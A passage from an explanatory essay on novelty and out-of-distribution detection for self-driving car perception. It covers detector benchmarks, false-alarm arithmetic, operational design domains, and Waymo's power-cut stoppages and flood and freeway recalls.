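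The two detectors performed best at night and in frost and fog, and worst in sandstorms, blizzards and rain. The fog result seems to contradict PEBAL's sharp drop in performance in synthetic fog, but the fog in the photographs may be thinner, and the objects are large, covering 13% of the pixels on average. With 218 photographs spread over six conditions, some of the differences between conditions could also be due to chance.

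The benchmark's makers propose a remedy of their own, DiffEEL. It adds AI-generated objects to the training images and combines two novelty scores:

S = H − E

H is the entropy of the network's class probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread across several classes. E is the energy score, which is low when the network's outputs for all classes are weak. A high S indicates novelty.

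Combining energy and entropy helps with cases like the foggy car and the mattress in the earlier two-class example. With energy alone, the car ranks as more novel, at 5.0 against 5.5 for the mattress. But the car's entropy is only 0.09, because "car" scores far above "bicycle", while the mattress has an entropy of 0.66. The combined scores are −4.93 for the car and −4.81 for the mattress, so the mattress ranks as slightly more novel.

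DiffEEL cut RPL's error rate from 61% to 47% in bad weather and from 44% to 33% in clear weather, so the gap shrank only from 18 to 14 points. The method finds unknown objects better in general, but its error rate is still higher in bad weather.

### Training in Germany and testing in India

A fairer way to measure the effect of a new place is to keep the test images fixed and change the training images. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025) did this with photographs of Indian roads in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. They trained each detector once on about 3,400 Indian images without unknown objects and once on Cityscapes, then tested both versions on the same 980 Indian images. They treated the standard 19 Cityscapes classes as known. They counted other objects as anomalies if they were on the road or within two metres of it and could damage a car or force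 it to swerve. These anomalies included tyres, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes.

For each version, the table gives the share of anomalous pixels the detector finds when allowed to flag 5% of normal pixels, followed by the usual error rate. All detectors except PixOOD also learned from examples of unknown objects.

| Detector | Found at 5%, trained in India | Found at 5%, trained on Cityscapes | Error rate, trained in India | Error rate, trained on Cityscapes |
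|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 97% | 79% | 3% | 93% |
| RbA | 96% | 79% | 4% | 81% |
| EAM | 96% | 72% | 4% | 95% |
| PEBAL | 96% | 80% | 4% | 65% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 71% | 69% | 67% | 80% |
| PixOOD | 51% | 33% | 39% | 74% |

The error rates suggest that a detector trained in Germany flags nearly everything in India, but by the other measure, UNO still found 79% of the anomalous pixels while flagging only 5% of the normal ones. Laskar and colleagues explain the difference by looking at individual images, where some obstacles score so low that the detector finds them only when the threshold is low enough to flag most of the image. UNO and RbA find about 80% of the anomalous pixels while flagging at most 15% of the normal ones, but the threshold must then drop much further before they find many more.

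An error rate of 93% can therefore indicate missed hazards as much as oversensitivity to a new country. The same caution applies to the ComsAmy results, which use the same measure. A carmaker would not choose a threshold that flags 93% of the street. It would choose one that raises fewer alarms, and the monitor would then continue to miss those obstacles.

UNO, RbA, EAM, Mask2Anomaly and the version of PEBAL in this test all work with regions. They give a pixel a high novelty score if no region with a known class covers it. This may explain why they miss some obstacles at every sensible threshold. If the "road" region covers a small rock, the rock's pixels get roughly the same low score as the asphalt around them.

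The detector can also fail in a new country even when the segmentation network still works well. UNO's network, trained on Cityscapes, labelled the known classes on Indian roads with an mIoU of 68%, compared with 74% after training in India. Most of the change in appearance did not harm the labelling, but the share of anomalous pixels that UNO found at a 5% alarm rate fell by 18 points.

Some detectors do much better when the monitor checks only the road surface. When Laskar and colleagues counted only road and obstacle pixels, PixOOD had an error rate of 5.1% after training on Cityscapes. Two older detectors that also score single pixels had error rates of 9% and 12%, and the region-based detectors ranged from 41% to 99%. On the whole picture, with its shops, crowds and parked vehicles, PixOOD was one of the weaker detectors. PixOOD uses features from DINOv2, a foundation model, and its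 low error rate on the road fits the finding by Keser and colleagues that such features work best for judging whole frames. However, Indian and German road surfaces look much alike, so this is an easier test than a road under snow.

Changing the camera can raise error rates as much as changing the country. A second test set uses frames from dashcam clips, also filmed on Indian roads but with lower image quality. When the detectors were trained on the Indian photographs, UNO's error rate rose from 3% to 90% on this second set, and RbA's rose from 4% to 29%. The clips also show different scenes, so the camera may not be the only cause. Even so, a carmaker that changes camera suppliers would be unwise to assume that its old test results still apply.

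### Small obstacles

Detectors miss small obstacles most often. These are clear examples of near-distribution hazards, because the rest of the frame is an ordinary road. Laskar and colleagues divided the unknown objects in their photographs into four groups by size in the image. The table gives the F1 score for three detectors. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector finds most of the objects and most of its detections are correct.

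| Size in the image | UNO | RbA | PixOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 29 | 12 | 22 |
| Small | 51 | 33 | 44 |
| Large | 78 | 71 | 51 |
| Very large | 68 | 70 | 20 |

All three detectors did much worse on the smallest objects than on large ones. UNO scored highest of the nine detectors tested on the smallest objects, but that score was little more than a third of its score on large ones. The test also excluded objects below a minimum size, so these figures omit the hardest cases.

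On very large objects, PixOOD's score fell from 51 to 20, although its results on small objects were better than RbA's. A fallen tree across the lane is more dangerous than a distant tyre, so a designer who picks PixOOD because it raises few false alarms on the road surface would need a second detector for large obstacles. Combining PixOOD with UNO or RbA, which are both strong on large objects, looks promising but would need testing.

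An obstacle takes up more of the image as the car approaches, so a detector that misses a tyre at eighty metres may find it at thirty. Scores for single images don't show whether the early miss matters, because that depends on the car's speed and how far ahead it has to brake.

### Rejecting pixels that look unfamiliar

The hazards in these tests are all unknown objects. A monitor can also miss known objects that the network mislabels, such as a pedestrian labeled as part of a wall. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rejecting unfamiliar pixels removes such errors.

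For each class, they collected up to a million correctly labelled training pixels and recorded the network's output for each, a list of 19 class probabilities. From these outputs they computed the class's average μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the 19 numbers vary together. For a new pixel with output o, the monitor computes the Mahalanobis distance to the class that the network chose:

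distance = √((o − μ) Σ⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

If each pixel had one number instead of 19, this distance would be how many standard deviations that number is from the average. For example, if correctly classified road pixels have an average "road" probability of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a pixel at 0.80 is five standard deviations away. The monitor rejects a pixel if its distance exceeds a threshold.

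Henriksson and colleagues set two example requirements for the system. The risk should not exceed 15%, and the monitor should keep at least half of the pixels. They define risk as one minus the overlap between predicted and true regions. They tested three networks trained on Cityscapes, and the table shows results for the one that coped best with new datasets. AUROC measures how well the distance separates correct labels from wrong ones.

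| Test images | Overlap without the monitor | AUROC | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation, German cities | 81% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation, Karlsruhe | 75% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 69% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57% | 0.69 | 0.07% |

The monitor worked well in Karlsruhe, which is near some of the Cityscapes cities. It reduced the risk from 25% to 15% by rejecting 6.5% of the pixels. In the United States and Israel, it had to reject almost the whole picture to reach 15%. Even with the risk limit raised to about 29%, the best network kept only half of the pixels in the American images.

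The distance also predicted errors less well as the network made more of them. For PSPNet, another of the three networks, a stricter threshold sometimes raised the risk because the monitor rejected correct labels before wrong ones. This failure is more serious than a high alarm rate, because an engineer who tightened the threshold as a precaution would make the remaining output less reliable.

The results are optimistic because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately for each image, which they acknowledge is infeasible during a drive. But they may also be too pessimistic in other ways. Every network failed the requirements on A2D2, even though that dataset comes from Germany. Its labels are more detailed, for example separating cobblestones from normal road surface, so some of the "errors" are probably disagreements between annotators. KITTI-360 follows the Cityscapes labelling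 rules, and BDD100K uses the same classes, but some of BDD100K's cameras don't point straight ahead. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from the country and how much from the cameras and labels.

### Objects that resemble a known class

A large obstacle can still resemble the training data, as a cargo bike or mobility scooter does. Laskar and colleagues analyse size, lighting, camera and place, but not resemblance to known classes. They also excluded auto-rickshaws from the evaluation because these vehicles are common on Indian roads, although a rickshaw would be a natural test of whether a detector notices something similar to a car. The evidence that detectors miss objects resembling known classes still comes mainly from image classification, as in the experiment with unfamiliar dog breeds.

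The evidence on false alarms is stronger. Detectors trained only on clear German streets do badly in synthetic fog and much worse on foreign roads, even allowing for the missed obstacles that inflate the error rate. But training on semantic and covariate shift together cuts the error rate on varied road surfaces to a fraction of a percent, and PixOOD has an error rate of about 5% on Indian roads without any Indian training images. Both results concern obstacles on the road surface, where a false alarm would be most likely to make the car brake. No detector did comparably well on the whole scene in an unfamiliar country or in heavy weather.

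To test whether detectors miss unknown objects because they resemble known ones, researchers could put a mattress, a cargo bike and a mobility scooter on the same stretch of road, at distances where they appear the same size in the image. They would set the detector's threshold beforehand, using drives without unknown objects, to give a tolerable false-alarm rate. If the detector found the mattress but not the other two, size could not explain the misses. The researchers would also need to record how the network labels each object, because a cargo bike that the car treats as a bicycle may not need an alarm.

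They could then drive towards each object and record the distance at which the detector starts flagging it continuously. The dashcam clips that Laskar and colleagues collected could serve for a first attempt, since they average 8.5 seconds and about ten labelled frames each. If the detector reliably flagged small obstacles while the car still had room to stop, the low scores on single images would matter much less. If it flagged them only when they were large in the frame, the warning would come too late at higher speeds.

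## Which novelties the operational design domain can settle, and at what cost

A car could not drive with a novelty monitor set to the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of normal images. At one decision a second, the monitor would raise 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds. If the car met a real hazard once in 100 hours, it would get 18,000 false alarms for every hazard.

Passengers might put up with one false alarm in ten hours. Ten hours contain 36,000 decisions, so the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.003% of ordinary scenes. Even if it caught every hazard, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. It would almost certainly miss some hazards. The best detectors trained on German streets missed some obstacles in India even when they were allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the normal pixels.

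Checking such rates also takes a long time. Engineers need about 30 hours without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the true rate is below one in ten hours, because a monitor with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in that time. Testing the monitor on 100 real hazards would take about 10,000 hours of driving.

### Counting over several frames

A system can use several frames before it acts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The system checks 12 successive images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection, even if those images aren't consecutive. The number of images depends on how fast the aircraft taxis, how quickly the pilot reacts and how hard the aircraft can brake.

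Pai works backwards from a safety target. The safety assessment allows the network to cause a failure in 4 out of 10,000 flights, which Pai halves because there are two signs per flight on average. From the resulting target, the method derives how many of the 12 images must contain a detection and how often the network may miss the sign in any one image.

The method concerns missed signs, but the same kind of counting works for false alarms. Suppose a car's monitor still flags 5% of ordinary frames but raises an alarm only if it flags at least 5 frames in a group of 12. If the frames were independent, about 0.018% of ordinary groups would trigger a false alarm. With 300 groups an hour, the car would get one about every 18 hours, which meets the target without a stricter threshold for single frames.

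Waiting for five flags causes a delay. At one frame a second, the fifth flag comes at least four seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in that time. More frames per second would shorten the delay but make neighbouring frames even more alike, and the calculation holds only if frames are independent.

Frames in a real drive are far from independent. Pai points out that once a network has stopped learning, it always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are systematic. If a shadow looks like an obstacle in one frame, it will probably look like one in the next four. The 18-hour figure is therefore too optimistic.

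### When an alarm lasts an hour

Rain is an extreme case of frames that resemble one another. Suppose there are five one-hour showers in every 100 hours, and a monitor flags every rainy frame and no dry ones. It flags 5% of all frames, the same share as before, but raises only five alarms in 100 hours instead of 18,000. Passengers may hardly mind if the car responds by driving more slowly until the rain ends, but if it responds by stopping, it is out of service 5% of the time.

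Engineers therefore need separate limits for the number of alarms and the time spent under alarm. A single limit of 0.003% of frames would not work for rain, because one flagged hour would use up the allowance for 36,000 hours of driving.

A long alarm can also hide a short one. If the monitor has only one flag and has already raised it for rain, the flag stays the same when a mattress appears in the lane. The car needs one output for conditions that affect the whole scene and another for objects in particular places.

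How often the monitor flags frames also depends on the local weather. In a city where it rains 20% of the time, the same monitor would flag 20% of frames. Pai writes that a network's failure rate in general depends on how often each kind of input occurs, and that carefully accounting for those frequencies is a key requirement when engineers define the operational design domain (ODD).

### Eight novelties on German streets

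A hypothetical example shows how the four views differ. A carmaker sells a car for use on German city streets, day and night, in dry weather or light rain but not in snow. Engineers trained its camera network only on dry-weather images from a few German cities, all taken with one model of camera. The class list includes cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but no animals or furniture, and every pedestrian in the training images is on foot.

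The table shows whether the monitor should raise an alarm on each view, which is a separate matter from whether any existing detector would.

| Novelty | Flag only new kinds of object | Flag any departure from the training data | Flag the network's errors | Flag anything outside the ODD | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowfall | No | Yes | Where it causes errors | Yes | Leave service, if possible before the snow arrives |
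| Light rain, missing from the training data | No | Yes | Where it causes errors | No | Slow down; collect rainy images, retrain and retest |
| A new city in the same country | No | Yes, if it looks different | Where it causes errors | No | Drive on if tests support it; store unusual frames |
| A replacement camera | No | Yes, if its images differ | Where it causes errors | No | Test the car before it returns to the road |
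| A mattress in the lane | Yes | Yes | If missing it counts as an error | No | Brake or steer around it |
| A wheelchair user | Depends on the class list | Yes | If the network misses or mislabels the person | No | Give way as to any pedestrian; add such images to the training data |
| A new sculpture beside the road | Yes | Yes | If a wrong label there counts as an error | No | Drive on |
| A deer | Yes | Yes | If missing it counts as an error | No | Brake, and allow for sudden movement |

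The maker excluded snow from the ODD, so the car should leave service when it snows. An operator can often make this decision from a forecast, without a perception monitor. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) describes a similar decision about rain. Waymo, a robotaxi company, withdrew its whole Bay Area service at four in the morning on 23 November 2026 because forecasters expected heavy rain and flooding. It had opened in Denver in September but was still testing its cars in snow.

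Images of light rain may differ from the training data as much as images of snow do, but the maker promised that the car could handle light rain. The lack of rain images in the training data is therefore a fault in development. Engineers could have found it before the launch, without a detector, by comparing the promised conditions with those in the training data. If the car instead left service whenever it drizzled, the maker would in effect be selling a car that works only in dry weather.

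The new city is also within the promised conditions. The maker therefore needs evidence that the network works in German cities it wasn't trained on, which the ODD doesn't supply. An alarm in the next city is probably unnecessary if tests in several such cities went well, but it points to a real gap in the evidence if nobody ran those tests.

A replacement camera, like an ageing one, changes the images while the car stays within its ODD. The workshop already knows when it has fitted a new camera, so a rule requiring a test for every new camera model would be cheaper and more reliable than a detector that might pick up the change.

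### Objects that nobody can exclude

The mattress, the wheelchair user, the sculpture and the deer can all appear on a city street in Germany, so the maker is responsible for handling all four. But the ODD can't list every such object or show how the network interprets it. For example, the maker promised to handle pedestrians, but the ODD doesn't show whether the network has labeled a wheelchair user as a bicycle or failed to detect them.

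Excluding a condition from the ODD is useful only if the car or its operator can tell that the condition is coming and avoid it. This is usually possible with snow, motorways or a neighbouring country, but rarely with a single object. If a maker excluded deer, for example, the car could not comply, because a deer can run out in front of it without warning. Excluding wheelchair users would be worse, because the car would still be allowed on streets where it might fail to recognize some of the people.

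The monitor treats the mattress and the sculpture the same way whether it is meant to flag new kinds of object, departures from the training data or ODD exits. But the car should brake for the mattress and ignore the sculpture, so the alarm has to include the object's location. The deer is a harder case than either because it can move from the verge into the lane in a second.

### Matching the response to the novelty

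The responses in the table also must happen at very different speeds. The car has perhaps two seconds to brake for a mattress and several minutes to adjust to rain. A workshop can take hours to test a camera, and engineers may need weeks to collect images of a new city. An alarm that always triggers the same response will therefore be too slow for some novelties or too drastic for others.

Each response can have its own threshold. In the aviation practice that Pai describes, a failure that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload may occur once in 1,000 flight hours, and the more serious a failure's consequences, the rarer it must be. By the same logic, a car could store a frame on weak evidence, slow down on stronger evidence and make an emergency stop only on very strong evidence.

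Even storing frames causes problems in a large fleet. At 180 false alarms an hour, a car that drives eight hours a day would store 1,440 needless images a day. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would store more than four million a day, far more than people could label. The engineers would have to choose a sample, which could easily miss rare objects.

Detecting a hazard doesn't help much if the response is wrong. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In a detector study, this would count as a success because the system found the hazard, but in the filing it is a defect, one that covers 3,791 vehicles.

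### Handle it inside, stop outside

A simple rule based on the ODD would require the car to handle any novelty inside its domain and to end the drive for any novelty outside it. This rule works well for the snow and the mattress, but both halves need changes to cover the other cases.

"Must handle" can describe the maker's duty or the car's ability, which don't always match. The maker has a duty to handle light rain, but a car already out in the rain can't retrain its network. If the network is making serious errors, the car should slow down or stop, even inside its domain. The same applies if a camera suddenly produces unusable images on a dry day. The first half of the rule should therefore require the maker to provide a safe response to every promised condition, and stopping is sometimes the only safe response left. But if a maker's cars often have to stop in promised conditions, the maker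 has not kept its promise, even if the cars stop safely.

The second half doesn't specify how the drive should end. If snow begins while the car is turning left across a junction, stopping at once is probably the most dangerous choice. The car has to clear the junction and find somewhere to park in the snow. Engineers therefore need at least enough evidence about how the network performs just outside the domain to show that the car can reach a parking place. This requires some testing in snow, even though the ODD excludes it.

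Some exits from the domain are also harmless. A car that strays 200 metres into Austria on a dry day, for example, can turn round. The second half would be better if it required the car to end or reverse its exit by a manoeuvre that engineers have tested in those conditions.

SAE's J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years arguing for a minimum standard for that state. He adds that a car arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. His examples come from a power cut in San Francisco.

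### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

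The best count of the stoppages comes from data that Waymo filed with a state regulator. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages and says that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars must have stopped more than once. Other accounts report more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently because they counted each stoppage as a separate car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) makes this mistake but adds that the stops lasted two minutes or more.

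Two minutes is a long time to block a junction, even if it is a short wait for a passenger. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

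The problem built up over several hours. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars operated fairly well early in the outage, but sent more requests for checks as they met more dark junctions in the evening. The company was still operating at 4 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, and the company paused the service at 6 p.m.

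A cautious rule can work on ordinary days and fail during a power cut, as a rough calculation shows. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo reported about 70 remote operators for its whole fleet, which KQED puts at about 3,000 vehicles. Suppose each request takes an operator one minute (an invented figure), so the team can answer 4,200 an hour. If each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, at different times, hardly any car waits long. But if 800 cars in one city all ask in the same minute, the last one waits about 11 minutes, even if no other car needs help.

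Treating cars' requests for help as independent is the same mistake as treating the frames of a rainy hour as independent. A common cause, such as a power cut, can make hundreds of cars request help at once, so the average request rate is a poor guide to demand on the worst evening. Waiting cars can also cause further delays. Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may need to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

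The accounts disagree on the cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Smith, who calls his explanations speculation, considers a loss of communication, a badly managed queue, and cars rejecting the operators' advice. The cause matters because more operators would shorten a queue but couldn't help a car that had no connection.

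The power cut is also only indirect evidence about novelty monitors. None of these accounts attributes the requests to a detector that flagged the scene as unfamiliar, and dark traffic lights had their own rule. But a novelty monitor that requested help whenever a scene was unfamiliar would run into the same difficulty, because a sudden snowfall or dust storm would trigger it in every car in the city at about the same time.

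Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts in the area, so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This effectively replaces hundreds of separate questions with one answer for the whole fleet. The approach is sensible for power cuts, but it works only for causes the company has thought of. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage the roads, power supply and mobile network together.

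The ODD would not have prevented the stoppages, because it covered dark traffic lights and, as far as anyone has reported, each car was inside its domain. An ODD usually describes what a single car may encounter and doesn't limit how many other cars may need help at the same moment. A company could add such a limit, for example by requiring that a remote operator answer within 30 seconds. During a power cut, hundreds of cars would then leave their domain at almost the same time, so they would still need a way to pull over without help and without blocking the junction.

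When a storm is forecast, the company can withdraw its cars before they get into trouble. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding. The Los Angeles Times adds that several cars had stalled in the rain that week. Five days later, the company withdrew the fleet ahead of the next storm. An early withdrawal also stops many cars at once, but in depots instead of at junctions. The drawback is that nobody in the area can book a ride, even on streets that never flood.

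### Changing the domain to suit the monitor

A serious objection to relying on the ODD is that the developer writes it. If the monitor raises too many alarms in some condition, the developer can change the domain instead of improving the network. Excluding the condition makes the alarms correct by definition, and including it lets the developer treat them as false.

As an invented example, suppose a network makes errors in 2% of dry frames and 12% of frames in light rain, and it rains a tenth of the time. Its overall error rate is 3%. If the maker removes rain from the ODD, the error rate inside the domain falls to 2%, even though the network hasn't changed. The car also loses a tenth of its working hours, which the error rate doesn't reflect.

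Narrowing the domain can still be the right thing to do. On the day in April 2026 that the car drove into the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow the "approved scope of operation", excluding times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The company was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. If the limits worked as intended, cars that couldn't tell when to stop for water met fewer floods, which made people safer as well as improving the figures.

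Such limits tend to exclude far more than the hazard. Waymo kept its cars away from roads that might flood because they could not be trusted to stop at flooded sections of faster roads. California went further in November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active roadworks (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Most stretches of freeway have no roadworks on a given day, but a ban on entering roadworks is of little use if the cars fail to recognise them.

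The freeway case also shows what can go wrong when a developer widens the domain. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo stopped using freeways in May, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. In November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone, and another tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. Waymo evidently restored freeways to the domain before it had fully corrected the fault.

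Defenders of the ODD can reply that the system of checks worked. The regulator overruled the developer, and the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. This puts the burden of proof on Waymo, as the safety argument requires. But the ban came only after cars had again driven into a place where people work, so the reply is weaker for the months between July and November. An outside check before the company returned to freeways would have been a better safeguard.

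Developers could also make it harder to hide the effect of a change to the ODD. Before choosing the monitor's threshold, they could write down the ODD and the evidence that each condition requires. They could then report results for every hour of the year in the city where the car operates, including the hours it stays in the depot. In the light-rain example, the developer would have to report that the error rate fell from 3% to 2% and that the car's availability fell from 100% of hours to 90%. Passengers and regulators could then judge whether the trade-off was worth it.
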